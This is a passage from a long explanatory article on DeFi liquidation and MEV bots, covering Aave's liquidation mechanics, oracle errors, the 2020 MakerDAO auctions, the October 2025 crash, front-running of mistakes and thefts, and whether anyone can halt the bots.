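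|---|---|---|
| Above 1,807 | Above 1 | Nothing |
| 1,717 to 1,807 | 0.95 to 1 | Repay up to half the debt |
| 1,575 to 1,717 | 0.87 to 0.95 | Repay all of it and collect the full bonus |
| Below 1,575 | Below 0.87 | Take all the collateral, leaving some debt unpaid |

At 1,550 dollars, the 10 ETH are worth 15,500 dollars. After the bonus, that covers a repayment of only 14,762 dollars. The last 238 dollars are bad debt, which nobody has a reason to repay, and the lenders lose the money unless Aave covers it. Partial liquidations also stop helping. The loan has less than 1.05 dollars of collateral for each dollar owed, and each dollar repaid removes 1.05 dollars of collateral, so the remaining debt has even less collateral per dollar.

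The bots therefore have to act while the price falls from 1,807 to 1,575 dollars, a drop of 13 percent. Riskier loans start closer to liquidation. A September 2026 proposal at Aave would have let people borrow up to 81 percent of the value of Bitcoin-backed tokens. Wright (2026), in *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips*, calculated that a borrower at the limit would then be 4.7 percent away from liquidation, compared with 6.4 percent under the existing rules.

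### How a bot carries out a liquidation

With a flash loan, a bot can liquidate the loan above in one atomic transaction:

1. It borrows 7,500 USDC.
2. It repays half the debt and receives 4.375 ETH.
3. It sells the ETH on an exchange.
4. It repays the flash loan and keeps the rest.

If the exchange pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1.8 million USDC and charges 0.3 percent, the sale brings in about 7,817 USDC. That leaves the bot 317 USDC to pay for gas, any flash loan fee and its bid for a place in the block.

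*Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (Sadeghi and Feinstein, 2026) cites an earlier finding that bots instantly liquidated more than 70 percent of eligible loans. Any user may compete to liquidate a loan, but few succeed. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) covers 18,750 liquidations on Aave's Ethereum markets in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the five busiest liquidators carried out 46 percent of them.

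The bots compete mostly on timing. A lending contract gets market prices from an oracle. Aave mainly uses Chainlink, in which independent nodes report prices and a contract records the median. The recorded price changes only when the market has moved by a set amount or a set time has passed. An update can make a loan liquidatable, and the first bot to liquidate it after the update gets the bonus.

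On layer-2 chains without a public mempool, bots cannot see an update coming, so many of them guess when it will arrive. Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Signals and Spoils*, studied 2,986 Aave liquidations on four chains on 10 October 2025. They classed a bot as speculative if it had sent identical copies of a successful liquidation in the same block or an adjacent one. On Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, 64 of the 113 liquidators met this test. Because one match was enough to label all of a bot's liquidations that day as speculative, the method may overstate how many were.

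The busiest bot on Arbitrum made 215 liquidations, 110 of them in the same block as the price update. It also sent 14,197 failed transactions in the surrounding blocks, about 99 percent of its attempts in those blocks. Wu and Öz described the same blind probing for arbitrage, but here the target is a price update. Sevim and Torres also found that price updates on Optimism help predict updates on Arbitrum and Base, because the separate oracle networks read much the same market data but publish it at different times.

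On Ethereum, Aave recovers some of the money through Chainlink's Smart Value Recapture (SVR) system. Bots submit sealed bids for the right to liquidate directly after a price update, and Aave and Chainlink share the proceeds. This reduces the wasteful race among bots but adds a step between the market price and the lending contract.

### When forced selling feeds on itself

A liquidation usually ends in a sale. The sale lowers the price, the lower price makes more loans liquidatable, and the bots sell that collateral too. Whether this loop dies out depends on a ratio, which a simple model can call m:

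m = forced sales that a 1% price fall triggers / sales needed to cause a 1% price fall

Each dollar of forced selling leads to m dollars of further selling in the next round. If m is below 1, the rounds shrink and total sales equal the first sale divided by (1 − m). If m is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and selling continues until the vulnerable loans run out or new buyers arrive.

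Suppose a 1 percent fall in price forces 20 million dollars of sales, and it takes 50 million dollars of sales to push the price down 1 percent. Each dollar sold then forces another 40 cents of sales, so m is 0.4. An initial sale of 50 million leads to further sales of 20 million, then 8 million and so on, for a total of about 83 million. If frightened traders then withdraw 90 percent of the buy orders, 5 million dollars of sales is enough to move the price 1 percent. With the same loans and the same bots, m rises to 4, and each round of sales is larger than the last.

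Liquidity can disappear quickly in a crash. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that the volume of Bitcoin orders at the best prices fell by more than 90 percent on major exchanges during that crash. In a 2020 model that *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) summarises, a lending system with 400 million dollars of debt could become undercollateralised within 19 days as liquidity dried up, and sooner if it started with more debt or a less liquid market.

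The other half of the ratio depends on borrowers. Some use Aave to multiply a bet, by borrowing dollars against ETH, buying more ETH, posting that as collateral and borrowing again. Chiu and Danisman found that these margin traders were 2 percent of borrowers but accounted for about 20 percent of the volume borrowed. Their median health factor was 1.44, against 1.84 for everyone else. If the debt is in dollars, the median margin trader can avoid liquidation through a 31 percent fall in the value of the collateral, and the median borrower among the rest through a 46 percent fall.

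Loans that become eligible for liquidation at nearly the same price are especially dangerous. On the evening of 4 December 2026, Bitcoin fell about 10 percent in half an hour amid alarm about the encryption behind cryptocurrencies. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) put the total loss in market value at 203 billion dollars in 24 hours. *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* (EconoTimes, 2026) described three liquidated positions worth about 45 million dollars. Another three, with more than six times as much ETH, had liquidation prices between 1,388 and 1,396 dollars while ETH was trading at 1,417. A further fall of about 2 percent would have exposed nearly 300 million dollars of collateral to the bots.

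How quickly a bot sells the collateral also depends on how it is funded. A bot with its own capital can keep the collateral and wait for a better price, but a bot using a flash loan has to sell within the same transaction to repay the loan. Flash loans make it much less likely that a position goes unliquidated for lack of capital, but they also lead to more immediate selling.

The feedback between liquidations and prices is strongest when a lending contract takes its price directly from one exchange pool. Sadeghi and Feinstein analyse an attack on such a contract. Within one block, a bot sells a large amount of ETH into the pool, liquidates loans that were healthy before the sale lowered the price, and buys the ETH back. The pool charges its trading fee on both the sale and the repurchase, so a high enough fee makes the attack unprofitable. Fees also make it more profitable to liquidate in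 several smaller steps than in one large one. Aave's use of Chainlink blocks the simplest form of this attack, because one pool has little influence on a median of prices that independent nodes collect from many sources.

Evidence that Aave's liquidations have lasting effects on prices is weak, despite the theory. Chiu and Danisman studied Aave's main Ethereum version from January 2023 to May 2025. Liquidations came in bursts, and the ten largest waves made up about 80 percent of the value liquidated. The largest wave, in August 2024, totaled $258 million. Small borrowers tended to lose their collateral first, and large borrowers tended to lose theirs in the two hours around the peak. In the hour before each borrower's largest liquidation, falling collateral prices caused 84 percent of the decline in the borrower's health factor.

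The researchers then tested whether tokens with larger liquidations, relative to their market value, fell further than others over the following 20 days. They found no statistically significant effect. Prices fell on average in the first few days, but the drop disappeared when measured against Litecoin, which isn't used as collateral, or an index of thirty cryptocurrencies.

The study used daily prices, so it could easily have missed a spiral that lasted ten minutes and then reversed, which is long enough for bots to liquidate a borrower. In the ten waves, borrowers lost roughly 5 to 10 percent of the value liquidated to fees. Chiu and Danisman put the total loss at 10 to 30 percent, including the gains borrowers missed when prices recovered. That estimate is on the high side because it assumes borrowers would have sold at the highest price in the days that followed.

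### March 2020: auctions without enough bidders

MakerDAO, another early lending system, shows what happens when bots don't bid. It issued loans in Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar, and auctioned the collateral of failed loans instead of selling it at a fixed discount. Bots bid Dai for batches of ETH, and an auction could close if nobody raised the highest bid within ten minutes.

In normal conditions borrowers did well in these auctions, because competition pushed bids close to the market price and the borrower got back whatever was left after the debt and a penalty. Bots had to hold Dai in advance and lock it up while the auction ran, so they could not use flash loans.

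On 12 March 2020, as markets fell worldwide early in the Covid-19 pandemic, ETH lost about 40 percent of its value in a day. So many people tried to trade, repay loans or add collateral that Ethereum's fees rose sharply. Many bots offered fees that were now too low, and their bids were still in the mempool when the auctions ended. Others had no Dai left to bid. A few operators noticed that they had no competition, bid zero or almost zero, and won.

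By a widely cited estimate, about 8 million dollars' worth of ETH was sold for nothing. Borrowers who had expected to lose a penalty and get the rest back received nothing. MakerDAO covered the resulting shortfall of roughly 5 million dollars by creating and selling new MKR, its governance token, at the expense of existing holders.

Here, unlike in the price spiral described above, the bots harmed borrowers and the lending system mainly by failing to buy. MakerDAO first gave bidders more time, then in 2021 switched to auctions in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts. A bot can settle such a purchase immediately, so it can use a flash loan.

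### October 2025: exchanges and lending contracts in the same crash

On 10 October 2025, President Trump's announcement of new tariffs on China set off a much larger test. Bitcoin fell from $116,500 to $102,700 within half an hour and ETH fell about 20 percent, according to Chaos Labs (2025), then the main risk manager for Aave. Some smaller tokens lost more than half their value in ten minutes.

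Bots liquidated about $180 million of collateral on Aave in one hour "without any human intervention", according to a post by Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, quoted in The Defiant's *DeFi Withstands Stress Test as Market Mayhem Wipes Out Nearly $20B*. He called it a record, which can only be true for a period as short as an hour, because the August 2024 wave of liquidations reached $258 million.

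Forced liquidations across the industry came to more than 19 billion dollars in about a day. Most were on leveraged futures venues, where the venue's own software closes a customer's position when the margin runs out, without any involvement from searcher bots. The total includes billions of dollars on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange that also runs its own liquidation system, though it is often attributed to centralised exchanges such as Binance.

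Aave's share was therefore about 1 percent. The comparison is rough because the larger figure counts the full size of leveraged bets, while Aave's counts collateral. Even so, a loop running through the exchanges could involve far more selling than one running through Aave's bots.

USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 66 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. FTI Consulting explains that many of the exchange's products valued collateral at Binance's own price. When that price collapsed, the exchange itself, rather than bots on the blockchain, liquidated customers who would have been solvent at the prices on other venues. Binance blamed overall market conditions for the volatility, but said it had paid $283 million to compensate users affected by the fall of USDe and two other tokens.

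Some venues also closed profitable positions to cover the losses of bankrupt traders, a practice called auto-deleveraging. This can expose a careful trader by removing one side of a hedge when it is most needed. Aave has no equivalent, and its losses fall first on the borrower, then on the lenders or Aave's reserves.

Chaos Labs reported about $400,000 of bad debt at Aave, or about $500,000 including losses it still expected. That is less than 0.3 percent of the amount liquidated. Aave received about $1 million in liquidation fees and another $1 million from SVR auctions, which left it with a net profit of $1.5 million. Chaos Labs was paid to protect the system it was reviewing, but the transactions behind these figures are public.

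Most of the bad debt came from loans of CRV and ENS, two tokens with thin markets. Someone had borrowed the tokens against ETH while Aave's prices for them lagged the market, which left debts worth more than the collateral. In one remaining loan, 2 dollars of ETH backed about 88,000 dollars of ENS debt, so no bot will repay it at such a loss.

SVR had also delayed some price updates by five blocks, or about a minute. During the delay, market prices for AAVE and LINK moved 45 and 32 percent away from the prices Aave was using. When an update like that arrives, a loan can go from healthy to insolvent in a single step. In the earlier example, the bots had a 13 percent range in which to act, and a 30 percent jump would skip it. Chaos Labs acknowledges that Aave avoided further losses from the delay because prices soon recovered.

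Borrowers took most of the damage. One user wrote under the report that a bot had repaid about 157,000 USDC of his debt and taken 16,961 LINK, which implies a price of about $9.92 per token after accounting for the 7 percent bonus. The bot repaid 98 percent of the loan, presumably because the health factor had dropped below 0.95. The user argued that the oracle price was too low, but another replied that LINK had briefly traded at $7.90 on Binance and that nothing could be done.

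### March 2026: a wrong price in a calm market

On 10 March 2026, bots liquidated about $26 million of loans on Aave even though the market hadn't crashed. An automated program that adjusts Aave's settings had published a faulty update, and Aave undervalued one type of collateral by 2.85 percent.

The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents ETH deposited with validators. It earns staking rewards, so its value in ETH rises slowly, and at the time it was worth about 1.228 staked ETH. An attacker who could inflate this exchange rate could borrow against value that didn't exist. Aave therefore used a safeguard called CAPO, which limits how fast the rate can grow. It takes a past exchange rate, called the snapshot, and adds an allowance for the time since then:

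maximum rate = snapshot rate + growth allowance since the snapshot date

The snapshot in use, 1.1572, was more than a year old. Its age had done no harm, because the growth allowed since then had kept the maximum above the market rate. According to *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' account of the incident, its software now tried to replace the snapshot with the rate from seven days earlier, 1.2282, an increase of 6.1 percent. But the contract allowed an increase of at most 3 percent every three days, so the software submitted the highest rate it could, 1.1919.

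The date had no such limit and moved forward as planned, to seven days earlier. The contract therefore added only a week of growth to a rate that was too low. The resulting maximum, 1.1939, was below the true rate, and Aave started using it.

Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous account that should be treated with some caution, gives the time of the update as 11:46 UTC. A second automated system, built by another contractor, BGD Labs, executed it one block later, with no human review in between. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, from another risk firm working for Aave, adds that this was the newly deployed program's first update.

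An error of 2.85 percent would not affect most loans, but Aave has a mode that lets people borrow more when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together, as those of wstETH and ETH do. Some users had borrowed almost the maximum, and the error made any loan in this mode with a health factor below about 1.029 liquidatable. Bots took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts.

The liquidators gained about 499 ETH. About 116 ETH came from ordinary bonuses, and the other 382 or so came from the pricing error, because Aave valued each of the 10,938 wstETH about 0.035 ETH too low. The bots could profit without detecting the error, since buying at 1.194 ETH and selling at 1.228 ETH is profitable whatever the reason for the gap.

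LlamaRisk noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes and alerted the other firms. Chaos Labs cut the wstETH borrowing limit to one token so that nobody could borrow more at the wrong price. It then used the Risk Steward, a role that can change certain settings, to correct the snapshot by hand. This restored the price but did not reverse the liquidations.

Aave recovered 141.5 ETH through refunds from BuilderNet, a block-building network that returns part of what bots pay for their place in a block. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, instead attributes almost the same sum to the builder Titan. Aave had also collected about 13 ETH in liquidation fees, and BGD Labs persuaded one searcher to return 41.62 ETH.

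TokenLogic, a firm that works for the Aave DAO, proposed setting aside 513 ETH from the treasury to repay all 34 accounts in full. After the recoveries, the net cost would be about 317 ETH. Commenters on Aave's forum supported repaying the users, but one objected to using treasury money, arguing that contractors would then have no financial reason to test their systems properly. He wanted the firm responsible to pay the money back. In the discussion that followed its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but did not offer to pay.

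### Do the bots keep lending solvent?

The three episodes differ mainly in how the system sold collateral and whether it had the right price.

| | MakerDAO, March 2020 | Aave, October 2025 | Aave, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of sale | Auction open for minutes or longer | Fixed discount, one transaction | Fixed discount, one transaction |
| Price shock | ETH down about 40% in a day | ETH down about 20% in half an hour | 2.85% error, calm market |
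| What went wrong | Too few bots bid | Some prices arrived late | Bots acted on a false price |
| Collateral affected | About $8 million sold for nothing | About $180 million liquidated | About $26 million liquidated |
| Bad debt | About $5 million | About $0.5 million | None |

Aave's record shows that thousands of liquidations by competing strangers can protect lenders through a sharp fall in prices. Chiu and Danisman found no bad debt on its main Ethereum version in 2024, a year that included the 258-million-dollar wave of liquidations. By comparison, an average of 0.59 percent of loans at five major US banks were non-performing. This comparison is biased in Aave's favor because banks also lend to people who can't post collateral worth more than the loan, and may still recover part of a bad loan.

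This protection is weakest for tokens that few people trade. When a bot has to buy a scarce token to repay a loan, it drives up the token's price and so the cost of repayment. In November 2022, an earlier version of Aave lost 1.3 million dollars on a trader's large bet against CRV, one of the two tokens behind most of the bad debt in October 2025. Aave covered the loss from its treasury and an insurance fund, but the fund has not kept up with Aave's growth. It held about 10 cents per dollar of deposits when the current version launched and about 2 cents in 2025.

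Bots can't help if the collateral is worthless, because none of them will pay for it. *How the rsETH Bridge Exploit Tested Aave's Solvency* (Thompson, 2026) describes how an attack on a bridge, a system for moving tokens between chains, brought unbacked rsETH into Aave as collateral and put depositors' money at risk.

A large pricing error can cause liquidation bots to inflict losses on lenders. In February 2026, the lending system Moonwell valued a token worth about 2,200 dollars at 1.12 dollars, according to Rekt. At that price, a liquidator can repay about a dollar of debt and take the whole token. Moonwell ended up with nearly 1.78 million dollars of bad debt. Aave avoided bad debt in March 2026 because its pricing error was small enough that the collateral still covered the loans.

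### Could people have stopped the error in time?

The bots in March 2026 acted faster than people could. The update took effect one block after Chaos Labs' software submitted it, and LlamaRisk, which monitored the market professionally, took minutes to notice the result. Even an emergency pause would have come too late for many of the loans, since somebody has to recognise the problem before triggering the pause.

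The error affected only two Aave markets and 34 accounts, and Rekt found no sign that the false price had disturbed wstETH trading elsewhere. If anything, the bots' sales helped contain the error, because the bots sold at the market price and had no reason to accept Aave's. An error spreads more easily when many systems use the same faulty price, or when the forced sales are large enough to move the market.

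This kind of failure can also happen in a market with an operator. Binance controlled both the USDe price it used and the liquidation software, and it still liquidated its own customers at a misleading price. As at Aave, an automatic system acted on a bad number before anyone had checked it. Binance could decide on compensation itself, while Aave had to ask its token holders and negotiate with an anonymous searcher.

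Chaos Labs called the fault a rare case that could arise only because the snapshot had gone so long without an update. LlamaRisk replied that the 3 percent limit was a known, fixed property of the contract, and that running the update on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the problem. LlamaRisk was also asking for the power to co-sign such changes, so it had an interest in stressing outside review. Its technical point is still convincing, because comparing the proposed maximum of 1.194 with the current rate of 1.228 would have been enough to reveal the problem.

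There had been warnings. Rekt cites a report that the same software had computed a similar mismatch a month earlier, before it was connected to the contract. LlamaRisk had also documented a fault in another of Aave's automated programs in February 2026. That program was supposed to raise interest rates more steeply when a pool was nearly empty, but it made the increase gentler and kept it below the stated minimum for more than 125 hours. Outsiders could see the resulting settings on the blockchain but not the code that produced them.

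After the March incident, some forum members suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations when a price dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that it could interfere with CAPO, which sometimes has to hold the price below the apparent market rate to reject a manipulated one. A pause in a real crash could also turn healthy loans into bad debt. In October 2025, prices for some tokens moved by more than 30 percent during a delay of about a minute.

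Delaying changes to the safeguard's settings would carry much less risk than delaying market prices. The snapshot had gone without an update for more than a year, so Aave would have lost little by waiting another hour for someone to check it. Chaos Labs has since promised an automatic check that rejects any setting that would put the maximum below the current rate plus a margin for expected growth. This check would have stopped the March update without slowing the October liquidations.

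## What do bots do with mistakes, thefts and traps?

The bots that liquidated Aave's borrowers in March 2026 profited from a false price without having to detect that it was false. Other bots also profit from lost money, badly priced orders and thefts, because their programs check only whether a transaction would be profitable. This check is easy to exploit, and people have built traps that took millions of dollars from bots.

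### Copying any transaction that pays

Most searcher bots look for one kind of opportunity, such as a large swap or a price update. A generalised front-runner can work with any pending transaction, including one that its programmer never imagined:

1. It copies a transaction from the mempool and replaces the sender's address with its own.
2. It runs the copy on a private simulation of the chain.
3. If the copy fails, it looks at the calls that the original made to other contracts and tries copying those.
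4. If a copy makes money, it broadcasts that copy with a higher fee, so that it runs before the original.

The test in the last step is roughly

profit = balance after − balance before − fees

Nothing in this formula depends on who owns the money or why the first sender was moving it.

Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos of the investment firm Paradigm gave the first well-known account of such a bot in August 2020, in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*. A Uniswap user had accidentally sent about $12,000 worth of liquidity tokens, which represent a share of a pool, to the pool's own contract. Anyone could have called a function in the contract to send this money to an address of their choice, but for about eight hours nobody noticed.

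Robinson wanted to return the money to its owner. He had heard about generalised front-runners from Daian, and he realised that an ordinary rescue transaction would show them which function to call. He and his helpers therefore split the rescue into two transactions. The first would activate a contract they had written, and the second would make that contract collect the money. If a bot simulated the second transaction alone, it would fail.

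The plan required both transactions to run in the same block, but Infura, the service they used to submit transactions, kept rejecting the second one because it looked certain to fail. After several attempts, they let the second one go into a later block. By then the first transaction had run, so a simulation of the second would succeed. Someone else took the money within seconds of the second transaction reaching the mempool.

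Their contract accepted orders only from their own account, but this did not help, because a bot could copy the contract's inner call to the Uniswap pool, which was open to everyone.

Robinson and Konstantopoulos recommended disguising the transaction better or, preferably, giving it directly to a miner so that it never entered the mempool. White-hat rescuers, who exploit a flaw to protect the owner's money, soon took the second approach. In September 2020 a group that included the security researcher samczsun moved about $9.6 million out of a vulnerable Lien Finance contract by sending the transactions privately to a mining pool, SparkPool. This hid the rescue from the bots, but the rescuers had to trust the pool not to take the money itself. The essay had predicted that miners would eventually start front-running too.

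Bots also fight over money that has no obvious owner. The blockchain data firm Bitquery describes a 2026 case in which a meme coin named after OpenAI sent its fees to a wallet known from an OpenAI test network. Twenty-four sweeper bots, which empty wallets whose keys have leaked, competed for the fees.

Some opportunities are public well in advance. In November 2026 the Sky Frontier Foundation, linked to the former MakerDAO, proposed repaying $25 million of a $40 million debt. In *Is Sky Frontier Foundation's $25M payment plan another gift to MEV bots?*, Toon (2026) questioned whether this would help the lenders when bots were waiting for the money.

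### A mistake worth 50 million dollars

On 12 March 2026, two days after the oracle error, a trader used Aave's website to exchange $50.4 million of the dollar token USDT for AAVE tokens. The trader received tokens worth about $36,000. yyctrader reports in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* that many consider this the largest loss of its kind on a decentralised exchange.

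Aave's website had passed the order to CoW Swap, where firms called solvers compete to find a route through exchanges. The chosen route used a pool far too small for the order.

A simplified example shows how a small pool can absorb so much money. Suppose a pool that charges no fee holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 USDC, and each token is worth $100 elsewhere. A user spends 10 million USDC there, raising the pool's USDC balance to 10.1 million. The product of the two balances has to stay at 100 million, so the pool keeps 9.9 tokens and pays out 990.1. The user has spent $10 million on tokens worth about $99,000.

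A bot can now buy 990.1 tokens elsewhere for about $99,000 and sell them to the pool. The pool returns to its original balances, and the bot receives the user's 10 million USDC, a gain of about $9.9 million. Traders call this a backrun because the bot trades only after the user, so it doesn't worsen the user's price. Without the bots, the money would have stayed in the pool and belonged to the people who supplied its tokens.

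CoW Swap described the March trade as a backrun. ForkLog, a news site, called it a sandwich, but the backrun alone can explain a profit of this size.

The bots apparently bid away most of the profit to get the position right after the order. Antoine (2026), in *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K*, traced $36.9 million to one bot. The builder Titan kept $33.6 million of that, and the validator that proposed the block, part of the staking service Lido, received $1.2 million. On these figures, about 94 percent of the bot's gain went to the builder and validator, and the bot kept about $2 million.

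Bankless reports instead that the bot that paid Titan made about $10 million. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* attributes a similar gain to a separate bot. If there were two bots, both figures could be correct, since $36.9 million and $9.9 million together are less than the trader lost.

The two companies involved explained the loss differently. Aave blamed an illiquid market. It distinguished price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price, from slippage, a change in price between the quote and the trade. Limits on slippage do not protect a trader whose quote is already very bad. CoW Swap blamed old code and failures by solvers, which had left the trader with a much worse route than necessary.

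The trader had also ticked a box that read "I confirm the swap with a potential 100% value loss." According to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, the trader received 327.24 AAVE, slightly more than the minimum in the signed order. The contracts therefore let the trade through. Aave's explanation correctly describes the mechanism, but CoW Swap's is more useful for preventing another such loss, because software could have withheld a route this bad.

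Aave promised to return $110,368 in fees, about 0.2 percent of the loss, and CoW Swap promised to refund its own fees. Titan reportedly sent its proceeds straight to the exchange Coinbase.

### A theft with many copies

Bots treat an attack on a smart contract like any other profitable transaction. The security company OpenZeppelin (2025) analysed an attack in which someone front-ran an attacker who was using a flaw in the staking service Meta Pool to create tokens without paying for them.

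The attack on sBOLD in November 2026 was copied more times, and there is a better record of where the money went. sBOLD was a vault run by K3 Capital, where depositors exchanged BOLD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, for shares. White reports in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* that the vault ignored small amounts of collateral when it calculated the value of a share. An attacker could therefore buy underpriced shares and cash them in once the calculation included the missing value again.

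The flaw could be used repeatedly, so a bot did not have to get ahead of the original thief. It could copy the attack and compete with other copycats for whatever was left. According to Bitquery's reconstruction, reported in CoinLab's *K3 Capital sBOLD hack*, 97 transactions emptied the vault between 7:25:23 and 7:33:35 a.m. New York time. K3 Capital paused the vault about 40 minutes after the first transaction.

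The first alert from the security firm Blockaid described an attacker liquidating its own loan, but Bitquery found no such liquidations. Their estimates of the loss are almost the same, at $3.42 million and $3.43 million.

Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) gives Bitquery's figures for where the money went. One copying bot withdrew $1.91 million, or 56 percent of the total. The original attacker, who had found the flaw, and a linked wallet received about $520,000. Block builders received about $1.78 million from the competing bots, more than three times as much. In one block, the bots paid 44 ETH, then worth about $77,000, for position.

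Titan built most of the blocks that contained the main bot's transactions. There is no evidence that it or any other builder knowingly took part. A builder's software, like a searcher's, selects transactions largely by what they pay, so both can process the theft of a vault without anyone deciding to steal it.

The March swap and the sBOLD attack divided the money in similar ways until it reached the builders.

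| | March swap | sBOLD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' loss | $50.4 million | $3.42 million |
| Withdrawn by the largest bot | $36.9 million | $1.91 million |
| Paid to builders | About $34.8 million | About $1.78 million, from all bots |
| Passed on to validators | $1.2 million | Nearly all, according to K3 Capital |

Builders bid against each other to supply the next block, and the winner has to offer the validator only slightly more than the next-best bid. In March, Titan could keep nearly everything if no rival had a block of similar value. In November, several builders probably had access to profitable copies of the attack, which would have forced them to offer the validator most of the proceeds. The payments in both cases fit this explanation but don't prove it.

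In both cases, at least half of the victims' loss went towards buying a place in a block. Finding the opportunity was worth much less, because other bots could find or copy it within seconds.

### The sandwich bot that took the bait

The profits of jaredfromsubway.eth, the dominant sandwich bot, are hard to establish. Public trackers estimate them by pricing every token a bot has left after a trade, and some of those prices are absurd.

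*When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines a sandwich that one tracker listed with a profit of $2.36 million. In its last swap, the bot sold roughly a ten-billionth of a COW, an obscure token, for about 50 cents, which implies a price of $4.999 billion per token. The tracker applied that price to the 0.000473 COW the bot had left. At Uniswap's price, that holding was worth less than one cent.

The tracker's 30-day total was only $4.749 million, so a few errors like this could account for much of it. They would also greatly overstate what sandwich victims lost.

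The bot's loss on 20 June 2026 is clearer. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* describes how an attacker created imitation tokens and pools that seemed to offer profitable trades. To trade in them, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts approvals, which are standing permissions to withdraw a set amount of a token. Exchanges on Ethereum routinely need them, and normally the trade uses up the approval or the bot cancels it afterwards.

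This bot left some approvals open, and the attacker later used them to withdraw the bot's real money. The bot held this money in two dollar-pegged tokens and in WETH, a version of ETH that follows the same rules as other tokens. In its *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, the security company CertiK identifies the leftover approvals as the core flaw.

Simulating the trade would not necessarily have revealed the danger. An open approval doesn't change the bot's balance, so a test that compares the balance before and after a trade still shows a profit. Atomicity didn't help either, because the attacker took the tokens in a later transaction.

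CertiK put the loss at 4,424 ETH, or about $7.5 million, and Blockaid's dollar estimate was roughly the same. Rosenmayr and Samadi put it at more than $15 million. The lower figure is more convincing because two security firms analysed the withdrawals and agreed on it.

The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that the attacker converted the proceeds into about 4,427 ETH and sent 1,000 of it through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money came from. Two days after the theft, according to a report carried by the exchange MEXC, the bot's operator wrote "Well played" to the attacker and asked for 2,150 ETH back within 48 hours. The operator offered to let the attacker keep the rest as a reward, and threatened to go to the courts and the police if the attacker did not comply.

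Sandwich bots had lost more in April 2023, when a validator exploited a flaw in a relay and took about $20 million from several of them, according to a *Post-Mortem* on the forum of Flashbots, which maintained the relay software. The two brothers charged over that attack were acquitted in November 2026, Chowdhary (2026) reports in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.

The 2023 attack exploited the bots' reliance on a relay to keep their transactions secret until the block was final, while the 2026 attack exploited the bot's own assessment of which tokens and contracts were safe. A bot that trades only well-known tokens would be harder to trap, but would miss many of the obscure trades that sandwich bots profit from.

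### When operators give the money back

Some operators return money their bots take, as one searcher did after Aave's oracle error. A larger rescue followed the attack on the exchange Curve in July 2023. White-hat hackers and bot operators helped reduce the losses, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, cited by CryptoSlate. One operator, known as c0ffeebabe.eth, returned about 2,879 ETH, then worth around $5.4 million.

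Bots copy transactions whether or not they are thefts, and in these cases that helped the victims. A bot can respond to an attack within seconds, while the victim may take half an hour to notice. If the bot's operator is honest, front-running the thief is the fastest rescue available.

But the bot only captures the money, and a person has to decide afterwards whether to return it. In an attack on Makina, another financial service on Ethereum, a block builder got ahead of the thief and ended up holding the funds. CryptoSlate objects that this made the victims dependent on a profit-seeking intermediary with no clear duty to them. The builder did roughly what Robinson and Konstantopoulos had feared miners would do, except that it took the money from a thief.

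Competition among bots makes full repayment less likely, because an operator no longer has the money it paid validators for position in a block. Suppose the main bot in the sBOLD attack had kept a tenth of its $1.91 million after those payments. Its operator could return $191,000 without using other money. K3 Capital offered a reward of 15 percent of whatever people returned, so the operator would earn less than $29,000. To repay the victims in full, K3 Capital would also have to recover money from validators, who had received it as ordinary income from proposing blocks.

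## In what sense can nobody halt this market?

K3 Capital could pause its own vault but not the bots that were emptying it. Others with power over parts of this market can likewise close a contract or even a whole chain, but nobody can switch off only the bots. "Halting" can therefore mean at least five different things.

| What stops | Who could stop it | How fast | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
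| One bot | Its operator, or to some extent the issuers of the tokens it holds | At once for the operator | Almost nothing |
| All bots | Nobody, short of stopping the chain | | |
| One exchange or lending contract | Whoever holds its pause key, if it has one | Half an hour to 90 minutes, or days to weeks for a vote | Everything else that people do with that contract |
| One kind of transaction | The sequencer, or enough of the validators | Often hours | Innocent transactions that match the filter |
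| The whole chain | The sequencer, or validators acting together | Minutes for a sequencer, often hours for validators | Every payment, trade and loan on the chain |

The response times for contracts come from *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), which covers 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026. In the 52 cases with verified timings, a few keyholders typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes and an appointed council in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks. These were the best-documented cases, so the typical response in other cases may be slower.

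### If one bot stops, do others replace it?

An operator can switch off its own bot at any time. Outsiders have less power, although Tether and Circle, the companies that issue USDT and USDC, can freeze their tokens at any address. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. A bot is exposed to such a freeze if it keeps its capital in USDC, but not if it keeps it in ETH, which has no issuer.

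Stopping one bot achieves little because another is likely to take its place. Anyone with an account and some money for gas can enter. Successful trades are public, so newcomers can study and copy them, and with a system like EVAGE they can adapt existing strategies cheaply. A bot's departure also makes the business more profitable for its rivals. Suppose three bots could make 610, 580 and 500 USDC from the same price gap because some use more gas than others. The best one has to bid just over 580 to win, so it keeps about 30. If its operator switches it off, the second bot closes the gap instead, winning with a bid just over 500 and keeping about 80.

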